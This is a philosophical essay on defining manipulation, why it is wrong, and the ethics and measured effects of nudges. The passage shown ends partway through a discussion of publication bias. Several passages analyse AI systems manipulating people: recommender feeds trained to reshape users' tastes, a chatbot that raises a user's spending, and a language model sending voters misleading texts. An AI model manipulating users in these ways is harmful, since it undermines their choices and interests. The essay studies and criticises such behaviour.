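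Subscriptions that are openly hard to cancel are a more common example. Designers call this dark pattern a "roach motel" because it is easy to get into and hard to get out of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that its victims often understand perfectly well that the company is wearing them down, but knowing this doesn't protect them.

Susser and colleagues hold that an open influence is coercion if the target cannot resist it. If she can resist but does not, they say, bad reasons have persuaded her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not.

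But neither label fits Janice well. Her father did not coerce her, because she was free to go on holiday and her parents' worry would not have made going an unacceptable choice. He did not use rational persuasion either, because he worked on her guilt instead of giving her evidence about the trip. Bad reasons did move her, but deliberately giving someone bad reasons and making them hard to ignore is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

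The converse objection is that plenty of hidden influence is harmless. In one of Klenk's examples, a nurse assists at an operation and affects a patient who never notices her. The hidden influence account can exclude this case because the nurse is not trying to hide anything. It is harder to exclude a teacher who quietly seats a shy pupil next to a friendly one, hoping they will talk. Her influence is deliberate and unnoticed, yet few people would call it manipulative. To exclude her, Susser and colleagues would have to insist that manipulators exploit a weakness, a condition they include in their shorter definition but treat as not strictly necessary in their longer article.

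Klenk's most theoretical objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, whether an act is manipulative depends partly on the victim, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. A car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride would not have been manipulated, even though the salesman treated him exactly as he would a less alert customer. Klenk also sees a moral danger in this view, because if people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may seem to be at fault when they fail to notice, and governments may prefer educating the public to regulating companies.

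This objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who sees through a lie has not been deceived, but the speaker still lied, and people don't generally blame fraud victims for believing the lie. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. Their concept of a manipulative practice also focuses on the company's strategy rather than the customer's alertness.

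A related reply is that manipulation requires the intent to hide, but not success in hiding. Susser and colleagues write that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation, and suspect that most apparently open guilt trips are failed attempts at secret ones. Klenk reads them as requiring that the secrecy succeed. Their text supports a compromise, in which attempted secrecy makes an act manipulative and actual secrecy makes the manipulation successful. Whether an act is manipulative then no longer depends on how alert the victim is. But this version does not cover Zaire's adverts or a roach motel, where the company may not care whether customers see what it is doing.

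Klenk acknowledges that secrecy helps explain how manipulation differs from coercion. If people willingly go along with an influence they can see, it is unclear what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion. Any account that drops secrecy needs another way to distinguish the two.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Brignull describes A/B testing tools that automatically put the winning design on the site. Such a tool can install a dark pattern that no person chose or even saw. Klenk uses this case against accounts that require an intention to trick. In another case, from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), a political campaign has a language model write an individual text message to each voter, and some of the messages are misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

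Some philosophers deal with these cases by keeping the requirement of intent. Susser and colleagues argue that people know all sorts of hidden causes shape their experience, and do not feel robbed of their choices by accidents. They argue that people do not, however, expect another person to be meddling, as in *The Truman Show*. If this is right, the campaign's misleading texts are a serious fault but not manipulation. In practice, however, a company could escape the charge of manipulation by automating its design decisions and deliberately not looking at the results.

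Another approach requires less intent. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they intend to get someone to do something and are reckless about how. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her little attention. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan is not conscious of wanting that. Baron's view would also cover a manager who sets her software to keep as many customers as possible and never asks how it does so. Neither example shows that the software itself manipulates, because Joan and the manager both have minds that can hold a hidden motive or a reckless attitude.

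People can say that an AI system manipulates without settling whether it has a mind, just as they say that a chess program "threatens" a queen without supposing that it wishes the queen harm. According to Klenk, Sven Nyholm has suggested that people might speak as if AI systems manipulate, and Pepp and colleagues have examined concepts of manipulation that leave out intention. Such talk is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the software is to blame and its makers are not.

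In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) separates the act of manipulating from what happens to the target. If Iago had been a robot without intentions, Othello would have ended up with the same false belief and jealousy, produced in the same way. If Othello had instead got the idea from a bad dream, nobody would say that he had been manipulated. Klenk concludes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can be the source of the injustice. It is difficult to say what "in the right way" means, because an injustice also explains why a robbery victim hands over her purse, and that is normally called coercion.

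The fault may instead lie with careless designers. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intentions does not relieve the people who built it of responsibility. But often one employee chooses the measure of success, another buys the testing tool, and a third writes the designs. Each may have been only slightly careless, even if thousands of people cannot find their way out of the resulting page.

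Klenk's indifference account builds on the idea of carelessness. In the 2021 version, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The person aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. The person disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's view, a manipulator need not want anyone to make a mistake and just uses whatever works. Klenk compares him to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk originally called the view "careless influence", but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

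For software, Klenk replaces the manipulator's aim with the function of the influence. The function of a "watch next video" button, for example, may be to keep people watching. If revealing reasons is not part of why the designers or the software selected the button, the influence is manipulative, even if nobody had a bad intention. This account covers the automated test, the roach motel and Zaire's adverts without requiring a theory of machine minds. It still excludes accidental effects, such as a tall person's intimidating appearance, because they are not aimed at anything.

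### Does indifference condemn too much?

Most commercial design seems to meet Klenk's conditions. A video service recommends a cooking programme because similar viewers watched it to the end, not because it would be good for this viewer. A shop chooses warm lighting because people stay longer. Klenk accepts that very many economic transactions, and much of what parents do with small children, will count as manipulative. He replies that we should not treat "manipulative" as a negative word from the start, and that whether a particular manipulative influence is wrong is a separate question.

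The reply is consistent, but it makes the accusation of manipulation much less informative. If a feed manipulates its users whenever it recommends something because they will probably watch it, calling the feed manipulative does not help distinguish a cooking programme from a video that frightens people into watching more. Klenk himself notes a risk that generative AI systems will count as manipulative by definition, which he says would not be at all helpful.

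The indifference account also has trouble with accurate information that is chosen because it sells. Suppose an online shop tests several product pages and keeps the one with the clearest and most accurate description, only because it raises sales. The page gives customers exactly the reasons they need, but the shop is indifferent to that and would have kept a vaguer page if it had sold more. On the indifference account, the shop is acting manipulatively. It would be more natural to say that the shop has a bad policy that in this case did its customers no disservice.

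Mixed motives are harder still. Many platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement but push down clickbait. Concern for quality partly explains their choices, but Klenk's definition does not specify how much it must explain. He suggests comparing what a system shows people with what it would have shown them if it had been designed to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. Researchers could then rank systems by the size of the discrepancy, but someone would first have to specify what a reason-revealing feed looks like.

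### Four axes for a system nobody told to manipulate

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They examine how each could be measured but do not offer a definition.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues read incentives from a causal influence diagram, a drawing with arrows that run from causes to effects. It contains the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the rewards that the system is trained to increase. In a simple diagram of a feed, the system picks a post *a*₁, which affects the user's later state of mind *s*₂, which affects how much the user clicks next time and so the later reward *r*₂:

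*a*₁ → *s*₂ → *r*₂

A system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. Here, the user's state of mind lies on that path. If the system is trained to maximise the sum of all its rewards, it can gain by making the user easier to please later, for example by shifting her tastes towards whatever is easiest to predict. If each decision is trained only on the click that immediately follows, the later reward, *r*₂, does not count and the path disappears. A longer planning horizon thus creates more opportunities for manipulation.

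The diagram depends on the judgment of the person who draws it, because beliefs, preferences and moods have no clear boundaries and an AI system may not divide up the world as its designers do. A company that trains its feed on immediate clicks may also retrain and adjust it every few weeks, keeping the versions that earn the most over the long run. Carroll and colleagues warn that this outer loop of adjustment can bring back the incentive that training on immediate clicks removed. The same applies to chatbots whose training rewards user approval.

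Carroll and colleagues add intent because a system can have an incentive without acting on it. In their definition, which implies nothing about consciousness, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances. If a feed's usual way of keeping a user's attention stops working and the feed finds another, the effect is unlikely to be an accident. There is no agreed way to measure intent yet, particularly in systems whose internal model of the world is hard to inspect.

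Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask them whether they are aware, but they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual test for harm, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The test is hard to apply because "without it" can mean several things. People's opinions change even when nobody manipulates them, so a user's opinions last year are a poor standard of comparison. The alternative to a personalised feed might be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and the personalised feed could be harmful compared with one of these and beneficial compared with another.

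The axes are most useful for showing what goes wrong when a definition leaves one out. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, even if it does no harm. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises would then be manipulative, because its purpose is to change what the pupil believes. If a definition leaves out intent, a system that tries something harmful once, at random, counts as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, so they would face the same difficulty with roach motels as Susser and colleagues.

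### Tarsney's test

Tarsney defines manipulation by its effect on people, because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous either way. He proposes treating an AI system's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. He treats a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under the same conditions.

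The idea can be written as a distance that grows. Let *c*\* be the choice a person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, *c*₀ the choice she would make without the statement, and *c*₁ the choice she makes after it. If *d* measures how far apart two choices are, the statement is manipulative when

*d*(*c*₁, *c*\*) > *d*(*c*₀, *c*\*)

Suppose a woman would endorse spending £20 a month on games if she knew all the facts and had time to think. Left alone she would spend £30, but after talking to a chatbot she spends £50. The chatbot has widened the gap between what she spends and what she would endorse from £10 to £30, so by this test its statements were manipulative, even if each of them was true. If the chatbot had flattered her into spending £25, the gap would have shrunk to £5 and the flattery would not have counted as manipulative. Susser and colleagues would disagree if she had not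 noticed the flattery's purpose, just as they disagree about the man who read the calorie articles.

Tarsney bases his standard on what people would endorse, not on what is good for them. A system that aimed at the objectively right choice might hide the side effects of vaccines or exaggerate the benefits of exercise, and he does not want AI systems to be paternalistic in this way. He also thinks that AI should meet stricter standards than people do, partly because it can tailor messages to millions of people at once. Selective truths could do far more damage coming from a personal assistant that someone trusts with nearly every decision than from a salesman.

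The test depends heavily on who sets the conditions. Tarsney wants them to be realistic enough that researchers could put people in them and observe their choices, without first settling disputes about rationality or values. But somebody has to decide which information is relevant. In a briefing for a person leaving a streaming service, the company might list next month's new series, while a consumer group might list the price and how seldom the person has used the service. The order of the items could matter too, so the briefing has a choice architecture of its own. A researcher could have each side write a briefing and check whether people's choices differ depending on which one they read. If they do, the test has no single answer for that case.

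### An invented example: three cancellation screens

The following case is invented. A streaming service sets up an automated test for customers who click "cancel". The manager asks only for the highest retention. The software assigns 10,000 customers at random to each of three screens:

- The plain screen has a large button to confirm the cancellation. It retains 4% of the customers, or 400 people.
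- The warning screen adds a true statement that cancelling will delete the customer's saved list. It retains 9%, or 900 people.
- The buried-button screen puts the button in small grey type at the bottom of a long page. It retains 14%, or 1,400 people.

The software makes the buried-button screen permanent, and nobody at the company looks at it.

Tarsney's test was designed for statements. To apply it to a whole screen, suppose that researchers later give the customers full information and a week to think, and that 400 people in each group would then endorse staying. The distance is 0 if a customer's actual choice matches the endorsed one and 1 if it does not. With the plain screen, 100 people stayed who would rather have left and 100 left who would rather have stayed, so the average distance is 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02. With the buried button, 1,050 stayed against their considered choice and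 50 left against it, giving 0.11. The warning screen contains nothing false, but 900 people stayed when only 400 would endorse staying. At least 500 therefore made the wrong choice by their own standards, so the average distance is also high, at least 0.05.

The table compares the accounts, and adds what they would imply if the plain screen had won the same test.

| Account | The buried-button screen wins | The plain screen wins |
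|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably not manipulation, because customers can see the obstacle | Not manipulation |
| Full intent required | Not manipulation, because nobody meant to obstruct customers | Not manipulation |
| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | The manager manipulates | Unclear: she was just as reckless |
| Looser sense for machines | The software manipulates, but is not to blame | Nothing to call manipulative |
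| Injustice | Customers are manipulated if the obstruction wrongs them | No injustice, so no manipulation |
| Indifference | Manipulative | Also manipulative |
| Four axes | Clear incentive and probable harm; little covertness; intent doubtful | Incentive only |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Manipulative: the distance grows from 0.02 to 0.11 | Not manipulative: this is the baseline |

The hidden influence account gives an awkward result when a company hides its cancel button. A customer who searches angrily for the button understands the company's strategy, so the influence on her is not hidden. Another customer may wrongly conclude that he cannot cancel online, but Susser and colleagues could not call this manipulation in their sense, because nobody at the company planned for him to believe it. On the mistake account, a customer makes a mistake if she gives up against her own better judgment,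 but not if she sensibly decides that £8 is not worth another ten minutes.

This is a borderline case of intent in Carroll and colleagues' thin sense. The software would switch to a different screen if customers learned to scroll down, so it adapts in order to keep them. But its only data are three percentages, so it cannot distinguish customers who stayed because the button was buried from those who stayed because the offer was good.

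The right-hand column matters most for the indifference account. If the plain screen had won, customers could have left with one click, and it would be strange to say that the company had manipulated them. It would still be reasonable to call the test dangerous, because the software would have installed any screen that kept more people.

Now suppose that an engineer opens the page on a Monday, sees where the button is, and decides to leave it there because the figures are good. Somebody now intends to obstruct customers, so an account that requires intent can condemn the page from Monday on, but not the identical page that customers faced when they tried to cancel on Sunday.

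## Why is manipulation wrong if it does no harm?

A buried cancel button harms people because they keep paying for something they no longer want. It is harder to explain why manipulation is wrong when it leaves its target better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has made her own considered decision to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her to stop her from returning. Suppose he greatly exaggerates how much her friends would despise her for going back, and she stays away and is safer as a result.

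Few people would blame Irving much, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help, so something seems to count against what he did. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, nothing would count against it. Manipulation can be worse when it harms the target, for instance by drawing them into an exploitative contract, but hardly any philosophers defend harm as the whole explanation. The term "process harm" labels whatever is wrong beyond outcome harm, but it does not explain what is bad about the process.

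### How strong is the objection?

Now suppose Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who has to find it. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must not manipulate her even to save the city. Few people would accept that conclusion, which resembles Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong.

If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the lives at stake can outweigh the wrong but not remove it, so Irving should still prefer an honest method if one would work. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, some circumstances cancel the objection altogether. If Tonya's plot is one of them, Irving has no moral reason even to look for an honest method.

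Marcia Baron combines the two weaker views. Playing on an audience's emotions in a drama or feinting in a match wrongs nobody, so the presumption that manipulation is wrong lapses in such cases. Where nothing cancels the presumption, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though other reasons can outweigh the wrong. On this view, the makers of a fitness app that uses invented deadlines to get people running cannot defend it just by pointing to users' better health. They would also have to explain why honest reminders would not have worked.

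### Autonomy

The most common explanation is that manipulation interferes with autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values. Susser and colleagues apply this explanation to online manipulation. They accept that targeted influence can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to "our capacity for self-authorship".

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with autonomy. She points out that manipulators leave their targets able to choose, and usually depend on that ability. Iago, for example, needs Othello to make up his own mind. One reply is that autonomy involves more than choosing. A saver who falls for a salesman's trick and buys a poor pension still has her own values and can still reason, but she is less able to achieve her own goals.

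That reply does not help with Tonya, who achieved exactly the goal she had set herself. A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that Irving reduced her autonomy that evening but increased it over the following years. This would explain why his act was pro tanto wrong and yet justified. But this defence treats autonomy as a quantity to maximise, and many people who value autonomy deny that anyone may override their judgment now to make them freer later.

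Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may even require it. The obvious reply is that the manipulation lovers would agree to is not wrongful. That is plausible, but it makes the wrongness of manipulation depend on what people would accept, and from whom. Patricia Greenspan proposed in 2003 that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship, and she doubts that autonomy is so central between people who are close. For example, people tolerate sulking from a partner that they would not accept from a bank. It is much less clear what terms govern their use of a social media feed.

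### People as levers

According to Claudia Mills, a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and will use a bad reason if it works. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it treats a person like a device to be operated. The idea comes from Kant, whose picture of rational agency was highly intellectual. If respect meant appealing only to that kind of agency, any appeal to feelings would be disrespectful, even when a friend tells Tonya truthfully that he is frightened for her.

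Massimo Renzo's version avoids this problem because he thinks manipulators need their targets to reason. In a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that the target's agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Iago uses Othello's capacity to reason, whereas a kidnapper uses force on a victim's body. Kant thought people must never treat that capacity as a mere means.

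A shopkeeper who offers a discount also relies on her customers' reasoning to make a profit. The difference must be that her customers can judge the discount for themselves, while Othello cannot properly judge evidence that Iago has arranged. Renzo's explanation of why manipulation is wrong therefore depends on his account of how it undermines reasoning, and on the unsettled question of which reasons matter.

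Tonya's case is difficult for Renzo too, because Irving is serving her ends. Renzo replies that a paternalistic manipulator makes the target's success his own end and imposes it on her, when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it. But a friend who argued honestly with Tonya would have the same end and might want it just as much, so the objection to Irving must be to his methods. Renzo's reply is more convincing when the target never chose the goal, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later opens up new careers.

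### Mistakes and other rights

Noggle's 2025 explanation follows from his definition. If manipulation works by inducing mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. Tonya now has a false belief about her friends, which is bad even though it kept her safe. An attraction of this view is that inducing a trivial mistake would be only a trivial wrong.

Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is wrong. If Tonya had misjudged her friends without Irving's influence, she would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have wronged her. Noggle could answer that a broken leg is bad however it happens, and that it is still wrong to break someone's leg. This answer explains why the manipulator is at fault, but perhaps not why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Jongepier and Klenk observe in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that people usually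 react to online manipulation with confusion, powerlessness or fatigue, so the experience of violation is a less useful guide there.

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that there is no special wrong to explain. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Gibert relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong:

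- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap.
- A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, so that he takes bad risks.
- A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

Parmer answers that several of these tactics are more controversial than Gibert assumes, and that the conventions of a competition may exempt the acceptable ones, so manipulation could still be wrong by default. Gibert also points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally a serious wrong.

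They also disagree about a case in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to introduce this right while denying a right against manipulation. This criticism seems a little unfair, because most people already accept that misleading someone can wrong them. Janice's guilt trip is harder for Gibert to explain, because her father may not have misled her about anything, and it is not obvious which other right he infringed.

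Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own account implies a direct answer to it. If turning people's reasoning against them is a distinct way of using them, then a right against manipulation may be one of the rights Gibert needs to list. In that case, she would not have explained the wrong of manipulation in terms of anything else.

### Who knows best?

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) accepts the Kantian objection that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. He adds a welfarist objection, based on how well people's lives go. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator replaces their choice with one that is probably less informed.

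This argument supports a general distrust of manipulation, even without proof of harm in each case. But it depends on who knows more. Irving may see Tonya's situation more clearly than she does that night, in which case the argument gives little reason to object to what he did. A company with years of data on a customer might claim a similar advantage, but its data may show what makes her buy without showing whether she will be glad she did.

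### Is manipulation bad at all?

Cohen (2026), in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects the assumption behind all these explanations. He argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that it is not pro tanto bad, because people constantly use it as a "social lubricant" to cooperate where reasoning would fail or backfire. He says manipulation seems bad only because people think of the most extreme examples.

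The absence of a shared feature proves little by itself, since different cases could be wrong for different reasons. The social lubricant argument is stronger. A host might flatter a shy guest until the guest relaxes enough to talk. An honest method seemed better in Tonya's case, but nobody wishes the host had given the guest evidence of his merits instead.

The best reply is that Cohen reaches his conclusion by using "manipulation" very broadly. People who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticise it, and most would not say that the host manipulated his guest. Even if they adopted Cohen's usage, they would still need to explain why the bad cases are bad. The example does count against the view that all manipulation, in this broad sense, is pro tanto wrong. It is less of a problem for Baron, who can say that ordinary sociability cancels the presumption. Baron and Cohen still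 disagree about who has to make the case. On Baron's view, a company that manipulates its users has to show why that is acceptable, whereas on Cohen's, its critics have to identify something else wrong with what it did.

### Adverts for a teenager who feels like a failure

The leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers is a good test of these explanations. According to the newspaper that exposed it, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and interactions when a young person felt like a "failure". The company denied targeting adverts this way but, as Susser and colleagues note, did not deny that it could. They can easily imagine banks targeting financially desperate people with high-interest loans in the same way.

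Suppose a company does what Facebook denied doing. A 14-year-old girl posts that she feels ugly, and within an hour she sees an advert for a skin cream. Different explanations of why manipulation is wrong require different evidence against the company.

| Explanation | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|
| Outcome harm | The advert left her worse off |
| Autonomy | The timing affected her decision in a way she could not take into account |
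| Treating people as things | The company chose the moment because her judgment would be weak |
| Mistake | She overestimated the cream, or bought it against her better judgment |
| Other rights | The company infringed a right such as privacy when it tracked her mood |
| Welfarist | Advertisers are generally worse judges than customers of what customers need |

Only the explanation based on outcome harm could require proof of psychological damage. The autonomy and mistake explanations still require evidence about the girl's decision, and if she ignored the advert, the company at most tried to wrong her. The welfarist argument is weaker here than for adults, because people often doubt that a 14-year-old is the best judge of her own interests. But that doubt is a reason to let her parents, rather than a skin-cream company, decide for her.

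The company's own records could be enough to show that it treated her as a thing or invaded her privacy. For Gibert, though, the invasion of privacy would be wrong even if no advert followed. The Kantian charge depends more on motive. A charity might use the same data to show the girl a helpline number at the same moment. She would have good reason to want that information then, so the timing alone does not show that anyone used her as a mere means.

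In microtargeting, campaigns or companies tailor messages to individuals' interests or personality traits. Jongepier and Wieland argue on Kantian grounds that manipulative microtargeting is wrong because it uses people purely as instruments. They object to the usual criticisms, which concern risks and consequences, including consequences for autonomy, because critics who rely on them would have to withdraw the complaint if the risks turned out not to be real. On the Kantian view, Cambridge Analytica could have wronged voters by seeking out their "inner demons" even if its messages had no effect.

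This argument does not condemn all tailoring. A campaign that sends nurses an accurate summary of its hospital policy selects its audience by interest, but it gives them relevant information to consider. A campaign that picks out anxious people because they scare easily, and sends them frightening pictures of crime, is much closer to what Mills described. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what each campaign sent and why it chose those recipients, but not whether anyone's mental health suffered.

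## Are nudges manipulative, and do they work?

Governments, employers and hospitals use nudges to steer people towards choices they think will benefit those people. If Irving should not have manipulated Tonya even for her own safety, the same objection may apply to a pension scheme that enrols workers unless they opt out. Whether a nudge is justified depends partly on how it works and partly on how well it works, since large benefits could outweigh a pro tanto wrong.

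### How five common nudges act on a choice

Defaults are preset options, such as consent to organ donation in a country where people have to opt out. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why defaults change choices. Opting out takes effort, so inertia favours the default. People may also read the default as a recommendation or a sign of what others do, or judge the alternatives against it.

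Framing means presenting the same facts in different words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. Salience nudges put an option where people will notice it, such as fruit at eye level. Social norm nudges tell people what others do, for example that most of their neighbours have already paid their tax. Reminders prompt people to do things they might forget, usually things they already meant to do, such as booking a dental check-up.

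Each of the five techniques can inform, prompt reflection or exploit a bias, depending on the details.

| Nudge | Informs when… | Prompts reflection when… | Exploits a bias when… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | it is honest advice from someone who knows more | people have to confirm it before it takes effect | people keep it only because changing it is a chore |
| Framing | the wording makes a risk easier to understand | people see both versions side by side | someone picks the wording that people overreact to |
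| Salience | it reveals an option people did not know about | it draws attention to a neglected consequence | people take whatever is nearest |
| Social norm | other people's behaviour is good evidence | people ask themselves why they act differently | people conform although the others' choice is irrelevant to them |
| Reminder | it supplies a date or a deadline | it brings a forgotten plan back to mind | it repeats until people give in |

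Some nudges exploit more than one bias. Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler and Sunstein often discuss, asks employees to commit part of next year's pay rise to their pension. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, explains that employees agree more readily before the rise than after it because people find it harder to give up money they already have than money they have never had, and easier to be strong-willed about the future than about the present.

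Hansen and Jespersen (2013) sort nudges into four types by whether they work through automatic or reflective thinking and whether people can see what the nudger is doing. The contrast between automatic and reflective thinking may matter less than it seems. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), people are no more susceptible to nudges when they decide automatically than when they deliberate.

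### Freedom and autonomy

Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism leaves every option open. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that this protects freedom but not autonomy. They argue that pushing people by anything other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own deliberation, even if they could still choose differently (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, 2018).

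Hausman and Welch compare two ways a government could protect people from their own carelessness. It could punish drivers who don't wear seat belts or, if subliminal messages worked, flash "Brush your teeth!" on the screen during popular television programmes. The punishment restricts liberty, but the driver knows what the government wants and decides to comply. The subliminal message removes no options, yet they think it may be the greater threat. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation can threaten liberty, broadly understood, as much as open coercion does.

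This argument applies only to some nudges. Hausman and Welch accept cooling-off periods and rules that make people choose for themselves, because these counteract poor decisions without favouring any option.

Thaler and Sunstein also reject subliminal messages because, they argue, people cannot monitor an influence they cannot see. Bovens points out that a government could announce that it uses subliminal images, just as it could announce that it uses nudges. He therefore argues that people must be able to detect each particular use of a method, as well as know that the government uses it. A watchful customer can notice that the cafeteria has put the fruit first, but a viewer cannot notice a subliminal image without special equipment.

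Bovens thinks that nudges work "best in the dark", so he requires only that a watchful person could detect them, not that a sign beside the fruit disclose them. This standard is close to that of the hidden influence account. It offers fairly weak protection, because a customer can see where the fruit is but not that the manager tried three other arrangements first or what the manager hoped to achieve.

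Bovens is less worried about nudges that help people do what they already think best. A worker who wants to save but never gets round to it is acting against her own overall preferences, and a nudge can correct that. Her colleague may have decided, after careful thought, to spend his money now. This makes it difficult for a government or employer to set a default, because the same one applies to both workers. Bovens also suspects that constant nudging could leave people less able to run their own lives, though he admits this would be hard to test.

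Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tries to define exactly when a nudge preserves freedom of choice. The nudge must leave the set of options intact and be easy to resist, so that a person who did not want to do what the nudger wants could easily avoid doing it. Gerald Dworkin objected that having an ability is different from exercising it. An employee may be able to fill in an opt-out form but never realise that it exists. A high take-up rate does not show whether a nudge was easy to resist. If 95 per cent of workers stay in a pension scheme, nearly all of them may approve of it, or many may have meant to leave but failed to do so.

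Martin Wilkinson argues in *Nudging and Manipulation* (2013) that whether a nudge manipulates depends on the nudger's intention and method. He builds on Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person decides. On this view, an ordinary reminder is not manipulative, but a surgeon manipulates a patient if she talks about deaths because she knows the word will frighten him out of an operation she opposes, even though he remains free to choose it.

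Neil Levy argued in 2019 that many nudges give people reasons. Someone who accepts the default pension may sensibly treat it as advice from people who know more about pensions. This is plausible for an employer's pension plan but less so for a shelf of fruit, which few customers would take as advice. The argument also depends on the adviser being honest. If an airline preselects its most expensive insurance, a customer who takes this as a recommendation has misjudged the airline's motive.

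Levy argued that "nudges to reason", which make people more receptive to evidence, are compatible with autonomy. Keeling replies that Levy has not shown this. Levy's case is easier to accept when the nudger's evidence is good, because greater receptiveness would also help a nudger whose evidence is misleading.

### Unavoidable jostling and deliberate shoves

Some defenders of nudges start from Thaler and Sunstein's point that no arrangement of choices is neutral, and conclude that choosing one on purpose is not manipulative. The surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death, and if she mentions both, she has to put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway carriage. He cannot help bumping into other passengers, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out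 of the door just as it closes. The shove is not excused because some jostling was unavoidable, and the same reasoning suggests that deliberate steering is not excused merely because some influence is unavoidable.

The story refutes the simplest version of the defence, but unlike most nudges, a shove harms its target and gives him no chance to resist. Suppose instead that Jones has to step left or right to let someone off, and steps left to avoid an old man's foot. Nobody would object, even though he chose deliberately which way to move. The surgeon also has to choose some wording, and she has a good reason if she picks the one that patients understand best. But having to say something doesn't justify picking the wording that will make them agree with her.

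Hausman and Welch similarly think that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, but that someone who shapes them deliberately still imposes their will on another person.

Much of the steering is also easier to avoid than the defence suggests, as the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued in 2005. An employer can ask new staff to choose a pension plan instead of preselecting one. A surgeon can give both figures and check that the patient sees they are equivalent. The cafeteria is a better example for Thaler and Sunstein, since its manager has no neutral way to arrange the food.

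### How large are the effects?

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, produced the best-known estimate. They combined 447 results from 212 publications, and their data cover more than two million people. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between two groups with how much individuals vary:

*d* = (average of nudged group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

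The overall average effect size was 0.43. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) repeats a comparison in which an intervention with this effect on IQ would raise scores by about six and a half points.

Publication bias can produce a figure like this even if most nudges do very little. Small studies give erratic results. If researchers and journals mostly publish the impressive ones, the small studies in print will tend to be those that overestimated the effect. One way to detect and correct this is to fit a line through the results:

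reported effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error

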